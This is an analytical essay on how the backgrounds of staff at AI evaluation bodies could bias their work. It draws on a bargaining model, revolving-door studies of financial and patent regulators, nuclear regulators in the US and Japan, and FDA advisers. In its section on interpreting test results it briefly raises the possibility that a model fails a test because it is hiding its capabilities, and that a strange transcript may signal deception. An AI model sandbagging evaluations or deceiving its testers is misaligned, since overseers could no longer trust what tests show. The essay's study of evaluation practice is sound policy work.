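At first, producing quality *q* would cost the agency *q*², plus a fixed ⅓ to set up a capable team. Its best choice would be a quality of ½, worth ½ − ¼ = ¼, which is less than the set-up cost. So it has no team, and any policy it made alone would be worth 0. The group pays 2 for each unit of quality. The agency will refuse position *x* unless the group supplies quality of at least *x*². The group's payoff is then −*x*² − (3 − *x*)², which is highest at *x* = 1.5. The agency ends up with a policy halfway to the group's position, with a quality of 2.25.

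When the expert moves from the group to the agency, the agency's cost of quality falls by 80% and the group's rises by 10%. It is now worthwhile for the agency to set up a team, because it could make a policy of quality 2.5 at its own preferred position, worth 1.25 after production costs. The group has to match that, and its best offer is a policy at position 1.36 with a quality of 3.11, so it spends more and gets less of what it wanted. The expert loses 0.43 from the change of position but gains 0.86 from the better quality, so she is better off moving.

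| Case | Position (agency 0, group 3) | Quality | Expert's net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays with the group | 1.50 | 2.25 | |
| She moves; agency's costs fall 80%, group's rise 10% | 1.36 | 3.11 | 0.43 |
| She moves; agency's costs fall 80%, group's stay the same | 1.50 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| She moves; agency's costs fall only 20%, group's rise 10% | 1.36 | 1.86 | −0.82, so she would stay |
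| She brings no new skill but shifts the agency's preferred position to 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this version of the model, the policy position changes only if losing the expert hurts the group. Otherwise, the agency gets a much better policy but makes the same concession. An AI company may well suffer when a senior evaluator leaves, but a movement that wants its members in government and has a programme to train more of them may lose very little. Recruiting from the movement could then give the government better tests without reducing the movement's influence.

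The benefit also disappears if the agency cannot use her skills. If its costs fall by only 20%, setting up a team is still not worthwhile. The group would remain in control and produce worse work without her. She foresees this and stays where she is. A government that hires a well-known evaluator but provides no computing power or access to models is in much the same position.

In the last row, the expert changes what the agency wants, which is the case critics of the safety community have in mind. The agency concedes more and asks for less quality in return, so the public is clearly worse off if its interests match the agency's original aims. Hübert and colleagues do not claim this is rare, and they cite older studies in which regulators from an industry did favour it. They argue that any skills the expert brings work in the other direction. In an evaluation body, which effect is stronger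 probably depends on the job. An engineer who builds a cyber range to someone else's specification is close to the expert in the model, but a research director who helps decide what to test has the power that the model rules out.

A more skilled expert is not always more likely to move from the group to the agency. If she could cut the agency's costs by 90%, the group would give up bargaining and the agency would set the position at 0. The quality would not make up for that, so she would stay with the group. If she could cut costs by 95%, the quality would be high enough for her to move anyway.

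The expert also has to stay for a while. If the agency expects her to leave early, it will not fund a new team, and without a team she has no reason to come. The two-year posts at the British institute carry some of this risk, although the institute already has a team for recruits to join. The model also includes only one interest group, whereas an AI evaluation body deals with several companies, a safety community that partly opposes them, and civil-rights groups that distrust both.

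### Where bias can enter an evaluation

These theories mostly concern agencies that make rules. An evaluation body produces findings, and its staff can bias them through the questions they choose, the way they interpret unclear results, and the outsiders they work with.

An agency can be biased in its choice of questions even if everything it reports is accurate. If a team of ten engineers assigns eight to autonomous AI and two to fraud, ministers will learn much more about the first danger than the second. In his discussion of identity, Kwak contrasts a regulator who feels like a steward of efficient markets with one who feels like a defender of the "little guy". Both may want ordinary people to prosper and still favour different policies. Similarly, an evaluator who hopes to prevent a catastrophe will probably design different tests from one who hopes to protect consumers.

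A company background could instead lead an expert to favour, for example, testing what a model knows over checking whether its developer kept its safety promises. People also tend to test what they already know how to test. The British institute cut back its trials of phishing and fraud partly because of its team's existing skills. A lopsided list of topics is therefore only a reason to ask what ministers requested and what the team knew about each danger when it chose them.

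Interpreting test results leaves room for bias because failure is often ambiguous. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, may have been given poor tools, or may be hiding what it can do. Evaluators who expect danger will suspect the tools and try again, while those who expect the model to be harmless may stop testing.

An evaluator's persistence can decide the result of a test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. In 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In 50 attempts, it is about 92%. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the model can complete the attack only because one tried more times. They could avoid much of this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate. It is harder to agree on how good the tools should be, or when a strange transcript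 is a sign of deception. Kwak argues that people who cannot settle a question on its merits fall back on identity, status and relationships, so background is likely to matter most in these harder judgements.

Evaluators also choose contractors, grant recipients and reviewers. Someone who has worked with a laboratory knows whether its work is good, and that knowledge is worth using. But the experiments on group identity suggest that people also trust their own circle more than the evidence warrants, and both kinds of trust feel the same to the person who has them. A narrow choice of partners can affect the rest of the work, because partners propose new threats to study and check the results. A reviewer who trained with the evaluator may well miss the same alternative explanation.

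An expert's background can bias an agency's choice of partners, which was the House Science Committee's concern about NIST's planned grants in 2023. This is the easiest kind of bias for an outsider to investigate. An engineer's private judgement about a transcript may leave no record, but a grant has a date, an amount and a recipient, and anyone with access to the file can check whether other groups had a chance to apply.

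## Financial regulators: what the data on hires from industry show

Researchers have studied the revolving door, the movement of people between a public body and the organisations it deals with, more thoroughly in finance than almost anywhere else. They can draw on public information, since court dockets name the lawyers who bring fraud cases, bank regulators post their CVs online, and penalties are on public record. Most of this research is about where officials go next and whether the hope of a job changed how they behaved in office. Far fewer studies cover where officials came from and what they believe, which is the main dispute over AI evaluation bodies.

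### Two predictions about officials who expect to leave

Suppose a government lawyer hopes to join a firm that defends banks. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, she goes easy on the firm's clients and the firm later rewards her. Under the human-capital hypothesis, she pursues them hard because a record of tough cases is good evidence of her skill, which employers cannot observe directly. Zheng's *The revolving door* describes both hypotheses and argues that fears of capture through future jobs have rested largely on presumption.

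Zheng also suggests that officials may try to increase demand for the services they will later sell. Someone who plans to advise banks on compliance gains from complicated rules and frequent enforcement. Zheng does not test this idea, but it makes the human-capital view less reassuring, because a strict official may be building a market for those services rather than serving the public.

### Lawyers and bank regulators on their way out

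deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later left for private law firms. The study judged strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. It ignored wins and settlements, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can be harsh or generous.

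Lawyers who left for law firms had been about as strict as the rest, except that they obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The evidence of stricter enforcement was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this defense work, rather than one at about the 50th, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These firms have the most to gain from lenient officials, so the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that the lawyers they hired would have been more lenient.

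Perhaps the best lawyers won more cases and received better job offers. The pattern held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school, experience and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving. They add that the SEC got tougher enforcement from these lawyers whichever explanation is right.

They also found some signs of favouritism. Among lawyers bound for specialist firms, those in the Washington office had fewer cases with criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers, and departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year. A bigger problem is that the SEC does not publish the cases it investigates and drops, so a lawyer who did a firm the largest favour, by never bringing charges, would not appear in the data.

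Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to track the job moves of about 34,000 people who had worked for American banking regulators, covering 1988 to 2013. At times and in places of severe enforcement, slightly more officials left for the private sector, and many more people joined the agencies. If officials earned private-sector jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left under those conditions. The authors think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join an agency to learn its rules and later sell that knowledge.

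They admit that the test is crude. It compares flows of staff across states and years, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a bank. Enforcement may also rise when banks are in trouble and need people who understand regulators, so more officials would leave regardless of how they had behaved. The study's figures on retention are easier to interpret. About 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later. Regulators with graduate degrees left about two years sooner than those without.

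The effects of these hires on firms are further evidence of why firms make them. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell in the quarter after it hired a former regulator, and that its risk management increased. The effect was strongest for recruits from agencies that monitor risk directly. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement, according to the journal's summary. The results suggest that firms hired for expertise, since a firm that was merely repaying a favour would have no reason to become safer.

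Companies that hire former regulators may also be paying for their contacts. When the SEC queries a company's filings, it sends a comment letter. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings afterwards than companies using other lawyers. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the difference. They would have known more of the current staff, but also more about current practice.

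Some studies of financial regulators do find leniency. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) cite research finding that insurance commissioners who later moved to the private sector were more lenient in office. They also cite a study finding that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions once they faced stricter limits on their later employment. So even the SEC evidence does not all favour the human-capital view.

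### Patent examiners did favour future employers

The most convincing evidence that officials favour future employers comes from outside finance, at the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant applications, and many soon leave for the law firms that file them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. It found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to their future employers.

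The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners cannot easily pick the strong ones. The study could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which rules out the explanation that examiners who left were simply generous to everyone.

A firm might still hire an examiner because he had approved its applications, even if he had not intended a favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann give several pieces of evidence against this explanation. Examiners who later left also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's postal district. They favoured firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations, although one would expect more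 if those firms simply had better inventions.

Differences between the two jobs may explain the contrast with the SEC. A trial lawyer works in a team, in public, against an opponent who can judge her ability. A junior patent examiner decides largely alone, under a supervisor whose approval is mostly a formality, and the firm sees the examiner's name on every letter. The data also differ, because deHaan and colleagues found no lawyer who had joined a firm he had litigated against. They therefore could not test for favours to a future employer, as the patent study did, and SEC lawyers who were strict on average could still have spared a few firms.

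### Officials who came from industry

deHaan and colleagues also looked at where the SEC's lawyers had worked before. This part of the study covers 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case. In 141 of them, the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and in 100 that firm had defended clients against the SEC. The study found no systematic difference in damages, criminal proceedings or charges against chief executives. That is reassuring, but a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. Litigators are also used to arguing for whoever employs them, so they may change sides more easily than a researcher with firm convictions.

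Duchin and Wang examined the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, 69% of whom had worked in the private sector before their appointment. Agencies under these heads issued 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the penalties were 486% higher. Their rules were also more likely to be long and complex, which fits both Zheng's suspicion and the human-capital view. The comparison accounts for differences between agencies and between years, but presidents do not choose agency heads at random. A president who wants a crackdown may prefer a former litigator. Private-sector experience also need not be in the industry the agency regulates.

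Older evidence points the other way. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) cites a study of the Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974, which found that commissioners with industry experience supported the industry more throughout their time in office.

Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, studied the US Department of Agriculture's approvals of genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Companies with ties to an official got better results, whether the official had come from the company or later joined it. The advantage lasted only while the official was in post, which suggests that the companies gained from influence over decisions rather than from expertise they acquired later. Katic also examined 17 independent commissions over more than a century and found evidence that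 agencies hire from industry for their own purposes, such as learning how to regulate better and winning the industry's support.

These results are compatible, because an official who used to work for a seed company could be strict with the industry as a whole and still favour that company. An average across all companies would not show this favouritism.

### How Dutch supervisors saw themselves

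Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure the state of mind thought to link an official's past to their conduct. Both worked at the Dutch central bank, which supervises the soundness of financial institutions. They surveyed supervisors there and at the country's financial markets authority, and analysed 254 anonymous responses. The average respondent had spent 4.9 years in the financial sector before becoming a supervisor.

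Supervisors rated their agreement with six statements about identifying with the financial sector, on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Another was about saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.2, so most supervisors did not feel strongly that they belonged to the sector. Four more statements measured professional identity, including "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". To measure task performance, supervisors estimated how their boss would rate them on matters such as completing their duties adequately.

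Supervisors with longer careers in finance identified more with the sector. An additional 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in identification. A one standard deviation increase in identification was in turn associated with a 0.17 decrease in performance, after adjusting for professional identity and other differences. Without those adjustments, the correlation between identification and performance was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

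The harm that past employment does through identification is the product of the two effects, 0.18 × 0.17, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.02 points on the seven-point scale. The study is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than that hiring from banks does much harm.

Professional identity made a larger difference. In the model that tests for this, the estimated effect of identifying with the sector is −0.20 for a supervisor with average professional identity, and it rises by 0.17 with each additional standard deviation of professional identity. The effect is therefore −0.37 for a supervisor one standard deviation below average and −0.03, or almost nothing, for one a standard deviation above. The two loyalties often went together, with a correlation of 0.40, so a strong professional identity did not require supervisors to stop feeling close to the sector.

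Veltrop and de Haan recommend training courses and professional groups to strengthen that identity. A survey taken at one time cannot show that this would work, because people who do their job well may come to identify with it. The performance measure is also an indirect measure of capture at best. It correlated at only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal appraisals, and it did not measure leniency, so a supervisor who was too lenient with banks could score well if the boss was too lenient as well.

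The authors also write that time spent at the supervisory body did not affect how strongly supervisors identified with the sector. But their table shows that longer-serving supervisors identified with it slightly more, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict for people in regular contact with bankers.

### Who sets the agenda at the SEC

The SEC used to promote nearly all its division heads from its own staff. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) traced these appointments and found that the practice had ended by the late 1990s, when the agency increasingly recruited division heads from the private sector. Cox and Thomas attribute the change to a need for outside expertise, the politicisation of the agency and financial pressures.

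Cox and Thomas, both law professors, think researchers have focused on junior lawyers when they should have focused on directors. Several layers of colleagues review a junior lawyer's work, which makes it hard to do a firm a favour. A director decides which problems the division pursues and how it talks about them, with far fewer checks. If they are right, the finding that lawyers from defence firms prosecuted as hard as anyone else is weak evidence about directors from the same firms. Cox and Thomas document who got the jobs, but they do not measure whether outsiders chose different priorities from insiders.

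Outside hires can also cause problems even when everyone follows the rules. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC until January 2017, came from a law firm that had represented large financial institutions. She had to recuse herself from more than four dozen cases because of her former firm and clients or her husband's law firm. Cox and Thomas cite reporting that her recusals sometimes delayed settlements and, in at least one case, made a lighter punishment possible.

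The SEC has long described private lawsuits by shareholders as an essential supplement to its own work, yet it hired almost nobody who brought them. According to a count published by ProMarket, only five lawyers in the enforcement division in 2019 had represented shareholders in such cases, and none of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done so. The article suggests that this may be cultural capture, though pay or a lack of applicants could also explain it. Whatever the reason, few people in the division were used to looking at a company from the point of view of the investors suing it.

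### What carries over to AI evaluators

The studies of future jobs apply most directly to industry capture, which is a particular risk where evaluators serve two-year terms, as many do at the British institute. An evaluator who breaks a model's safeguards is in a position like the SEC lawyer's, because the work shows skill that a company may want to hire. Deciding that an ambiguous result does not deserve another week of testing is closer to the patent examiner's work, because few people see the decision and the company benefits from it. Together, the finance and patent studies suggest that job prospects could make evaluators tougher when they test safeguards and more lenient when they decide whether to keep testing.

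The useful comparison is between how evaluators who came from a company treat that company and how they treat its rivals. Such comparisons were possible in the patent study because it covered a million decisions. The American centre's record contains only a few dozen evaluations, far too few to reveal a bias of 10 or 15%, so a government would have to examine individual decisions instead.

None of these studies measures a belief like the conviction that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of them measure leniency, but an institute ideologically captured by the safety community might test more models, publish more warnings and demand more safeguards. It would look strict on measures like Duchin and Wang's, even if it was neglecting the dangers that mattered most to the public. The ProMarket count is a better model for investigating this kind of capture because it shows which kinds of experience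 are missing. At an AI institute, one could count the people who have investigated fraud or audited algorithms for discrimination.

Zheng's idea about expanding the market also applies to AI evaluation, for nonprofits as well as companies. An evaluator who expects to work for a testing organisation gains if governments decide that more testing is necessary, and so has a reason to emphasise danger even without any prior belief in it.

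The Dutch finding on professional identity is encouraging about hires from AI companies, since an evaluator can feel close to a former employer and still take pride in examining it. It is less clear whether a stronger professional identity would also help with hires from the safety community. Banking and bank supervision are separate occupations, but much of the practice of testing models for catastrophic risk developed within that community. Identifying more strongly as an evaluator might therefore strengthen the loyalty that critics worry about, unless the profession also includes people who learned testing elsewhere.

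## Nuclear regulators: one small profession on both sides

When the United States began to regulate civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, almost everyone who understood reactors had learned about them on secret government projects. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly over reactors and their fuel. Engineers could learn the work at government weapons or research laboratories, in Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme to build reactors for the navy, or at contractors such as Westinghouse and General Electric. Universities had barely started to teach it. A regulator therefore had to hire from this group to have staff who could read a reactor design.

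In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe. The people who did these jobs often had the same training but did not all think alike. Edward Teller, a weapons physicist and a lifelong enthusiast for nuclear technology, had chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee, which some colleagues thought so cautious that it obstructed new reactors. In 1972 the AEC held hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks, and engineers from its own laboratories doubted the evidence that the systems would work. Milton Shaw, a veteran of Rickover's programme, belonged to the same profession as his critics, but his job as the AEC's head of reactor development was to get reactors built. He had put a new type of reactor ahead of safety research on existing ones.

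The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's research and promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Its regulatory staff moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with a changed mandate and most of the same people.

### What investigators blamed for Three Mile Island

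On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, made 12 findings about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first was about the agency's outlook. A serving commissioner had said the NRC was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry", four years after Congress had taken that job away. In the last finding, Kemeny's commission attributed the NRC's inability to keep plants acceptably safe to its "organization, staff, and attitudes".

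Most of the findings in between were about procedure and organisation. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. Applicants had to analyse what would happen if one component failed, but not if two failed independently, as they did at Three Mile Island. The strictest reviews covered only equipment labelled "safety-related". The valve that stuck open lacked that label because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve lacked it because the first was in front. Shortly before the accident, the plant's main NRC inspector had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

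The NRC had also received a warning. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, had interrupted emergency cooling during an incident. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978 and made no progress for about five months, so he went directly to two commissioners. They thought his complaint deserved further study, but they met him only a week before the accident. The inspector's background had not stopped him from seeing the danger, but his agency had no reliable way to act on his warning.

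The Kemeny commission did find one bias that could plausibly have come from the staff's training. It described "a persistent assumption that plant safety is assured by engineered equipment", and a matching neglect of the people who ran it. No NRC office specifically studied how operators and machines worked together, and the agency's account of Davis-Besse appeared under "valve malfunction" rather than "operator error". This bias is different from loyalty to the industry, because reactor engineers who disliked the power companies could have had it too.

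The NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but opposition from an industry association delayed them.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. His report, published in January 1980, put more weight on management than on equipment and found that nobody was really running the agency. Rogovin and the Kemeny commission both recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The Kemeny commission's *Commission Recommendations* called for an administrator from outside the NRC and a separate oversight committee that would include experts in public health and the environment, at least one state governor and members of the public. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power. The General Accounting Office's *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident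 in History* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations, reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

The NRC's first four years suggest that a new mandate does not quickly change an agency's habits. They are weaker evidence that the habits persisted because of the staff who came from the AEC, since the NRC also inherited the AEC's rules and procedures.

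### Japan: a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Its officials were METI employees who could expect to move to other jobs in the ministry.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, NAIIC (2012). The commission held 900 hours of hearings, and its ten members included two doctors, two lawyers, a seismologist, a diplomat and a local resident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, found that each inquiry's sponsor expected the others to be biased, and that this affected how the sponsors chose members.

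The Diet commission called the relationship between the regulator and the power companies a typical example of "regulatory capture". Suzuki quotes its reasoning at length in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of a ten-year review of the accident. Regulators and companies had both insisted that nuclear power was safe, so both stood to lose if a safety problem closed a reactor or helped opponents in court. The companies' federation lobbied regulators and academics, and the commission found that a revision of the earthquake guidelines had been weakened and discussions of severe accidents had been improper.

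These findings roughly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, which a list of former employers could not meet. Suzuki also attributes capture to the companies' technical advantage over their regulator, much as McCarty's model predicts. On that account, METI's officials were vulnerable partly because they knew too little about reactors, so hiring more people from the nuclear profession might have helped.

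The government decided to replace the agency with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and to stop its staff from returning to ministries that promoted nuclear power. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* in February 2012 that the planned "no-return" rule would cover only seven senior posts out of 485. Officials feared that nobody would want to join without a way back. METI staff would fill 354 posts, or 73%, and the new body expected to hire only 12 people of its own in its first year. Japan's financial regulator had adopted a similar rule for senior officials when it separated from the finance ministry in 1998, but a senior official went back in 2009.

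The law that the Diet passed in June 2012 was stricter because it applied the rule to all the authority's staff, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. The government also barred anyone who had worked for a nuclear company in the previous three years from becoming the authority's chairman or a commissioner, as Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided* reported.

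The no-return rule limits where officials can go next but does not stop the authority from being led by people who came from METI. In July 2022, officials who had started their careers at METI took the top three posts in the authority's secretariat. This may be the expected result of METI staff transferring in 2012, being unable to return, and rising through the ranks. The rule can therefore weaken an official's reason to please METI without removing old friendships or habits of thought.

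Some evidence suggests that the rule made recruitment harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. JAIF, an industry association, reported that advisers who discussed the authority's organisation before a review of the law said the rule impeded hiring highly qualified staff. The authority gained several hundred specialists in 2014 by absorbing a government body that had provided technical support to the old regulator. By 2025 it had 1,064 employees.

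The Nuclear Regulation Authority has also borrowed staff from the companies it regulates. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) says that these secondments have increased significantly since 2012 and that some seconded staff work in licensing departments. CNIC, which campaigns against nuclear power, acknowledges that they are a fairly small share of the staff and may not work on matters involving the company that sent them. CNIC does not show that any of them influenced a decision. Still, a rule aimed at ministries did not cover secondments from the industry.

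The clearest drawback of the authority's independence was in its dealings with the power companies. Shunichi Tanaka, its first chairman, wanted every discussion with them to take place in public, although Suzuki cites press reports that the authority settled its policy on volcanic ash at one company in private before the public meeting. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the ten-year review that the Japanese regulators had "isolated themselves" to prove their independence, and that the resulting rules were killing the industry. Suzuki argues that companies now meet each safety requirement and then stop, and that they cannot easily suggest a better method in front of an audience that distrusts them. Some of his evidence comes from company executives, who have an interest in looser rules.

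Critics had thus come to see an authority staffed largely from METI as too strict. Opponents of nuclear power had objected to Tanaka's appointment because he had spent most of his career in nuclear research. In November 2024 the authority for the first time rejected an application to restart a reactor, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the site. People from the old system could evidently enforce rules that the old system had avoided, at least when they worked in a separate agency with a clear safety mandate and the public had just lived through a disaster.

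### Commissioners accused of opposing nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have also faced the opposite charge, that their beliefs make them too strict. The best-known case is Gregory Jaczko, a physicist who joined the NRC in 2005 and chaired it from 2009 to 2012. He had worked in Congress for Edward Markey, a critic of the nuclear industry, and Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the nuclear waste store planned for Yucca Mountain in his state.

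As chairman, Jaczko told NRC staff to begin closing down their review of Yucca Mountain. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2011 that Jaczko had acted within his powers but had not been forthcoming with the other commissioners about what this involved. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had broken the law by halting the review. A critic has a good case that the agency departed from its legal remit in the way Jaczko's former employer wanted. But President Obama also opposed the site, and his administration had tried to withdraw the application. The president's policy and Jaczko's own views would have led to the same decision, so political control could explain it as easily as ideological capture.

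In October 2011 the other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about how Jaczko treated them and the staff. He denied bullying anyone, and his supporters thought the dispute was really about how fast to require safety improvements after Fukushima. In February 2012 he cast the only vote against licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, because the licence did not guarantee those improvements. He resigned that year and later wrote a book arguing against nuclear power.

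The two episodes had different outcomes because Jaczko had different powers in each. He had one vote in five on the Vogtle licence and lost. On Yucca Mountain he could use the chairman's control of staff and budgets, which Carter had strengthened after Three Mile Island. If Carter had instead replaced the commission with a single administrator, as the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries recommended, Jaczko in that post might have been able to refuse the Vogtle licence by himself.

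Jeff Baran, another former congressional aide, lost his seat in 2023 when the Senate did not vote on his renomination. His opponents, including some pro-nuclear environmentalists, objected mainly to his votes for stricter rules. It is fairer to judge a regulator by his votes than by his former employer, although a preference for strict rules does not show that the rules were wrong.

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump extended the charge of excessive caution to the whole NRC. He accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost, and noted that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The NRC licensed those two, the Vogtle reactors, in 2012, and they started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 after long construction delays. Utilities had begun cancelling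 reactor orders before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and costs rose. Regulation added to those costs, but the number of finished reactors doesn't show how much of the decline regulation caused, let alone how much the staff's outlook did.

The order told the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its rules. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, which weakened the agency's independence from the White House. By September 2026 the reforms covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on set thresholds instead. The two Democrats asked for the scientific basis of that change and for any formal dissents by NRC staff. Law360's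 *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order told the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress removed in 1974.

Other changes are more defensible than that description suggests. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, completed in October, that lets companies support their applications with data from reactors tested under the Energy and War departments. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, but applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences between the test reactor and their own. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also limited the work of its independent safety advisers to new designs and significant safety issues. The Kemeny commission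 had recommended that these advisers not be required to review every application, but it also wanted them to have more staff and a right to intervene in licensing hearings.

The NRC has lost many of its experts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found a net loss of about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress gave the agency powers in 2024 to hire directly and pay more, but two years later the NRC had used neither and had awarded only $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. An NRC official quoted in Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official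 says* (2026) said that AI was shortening reviews. That may make up for some of the lost labour, but the agency still needs people who can tell when a review is wrong.

### Where people came from and what their agency asked of them

In both the United States and Japan, reformers created a separate regulator and staffed it largely from the old one. The NRC kept much of the AEC's outlook, whereas the Japanese authority soon became much stricter than its predecessor. The timing probably explains part of the difference, since Japan's reform followed a disaster and the American one preceded Three Mile Island. Japan also rewrote its safety standards at the same time. These cases can't isolate the effect of staffing, but they suggest that where officials used to work is a poor predictor of how strict an agency will be, and that moving the same people to a new agency achieves little if their procedures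 stay the same.

An AI evaluation body's parent department therefore matters as much as its staff's backgrounds. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, so it has some of the AEC's conflict of purpose, whoever works there. Britain's institute was in a similar position until it moved to the Cabinet Office.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm excessive caution can do. An overcautious NRC commissioner can help keep a safe reactor from opening because the NRC can refuse a licence, but an overcautious evaluator at the British or American AI body cannot block a model in the same way.

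Nuclear regulators also have more evidence to check their beliefs against than AI evaluators do. Physicists can measure a radiation dose in units that both sides accept, and American plants must report important incidents to the NRC. Davis-Besse showed that such reports are useless if nobody studies them, but the reports let investigators establish afterwards who had been right. AI evaluators have a short record of incidents and still disagree about what some of their tests measure. They are closer to the AEC's staff in the 1950s than to the NRC's today, and it would be hard to prove that their fear of catastrophe, or lack of it, was mistaken.

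## Public-health agencies: conflicted advisers, activists and dismissals

Researchers can compare American drug advisers' votes with records of which companies were paying them, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes transcripts of its advisory committee meetings and an official opens each meeting by reading out the members' financial conflicts. Nobody has a comparable record for nuclear engineers or AI evaluators.

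The FDA's advisory committees consist mostly of outside scientists, who advise agency staff on difficult decisions. In 2001, about a fifth of new drug approvals followed a committee meeting. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the agency acted in line with most committee votes between 2010 and 2021, but it consulted committees less over time and tended to favour approval when it disagreed with them.

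The people who know most about a new heart drug have often run trials of other heart drugs, and companies pay for many of those trials. Excluding these people can leave a committee without the expertise it needs. No cardiologist took part when a committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A government that wants experienced AI testers faces much the same choice between accepting conflicts of interest and losing expertise.

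### Waivers, disclosure and recusal

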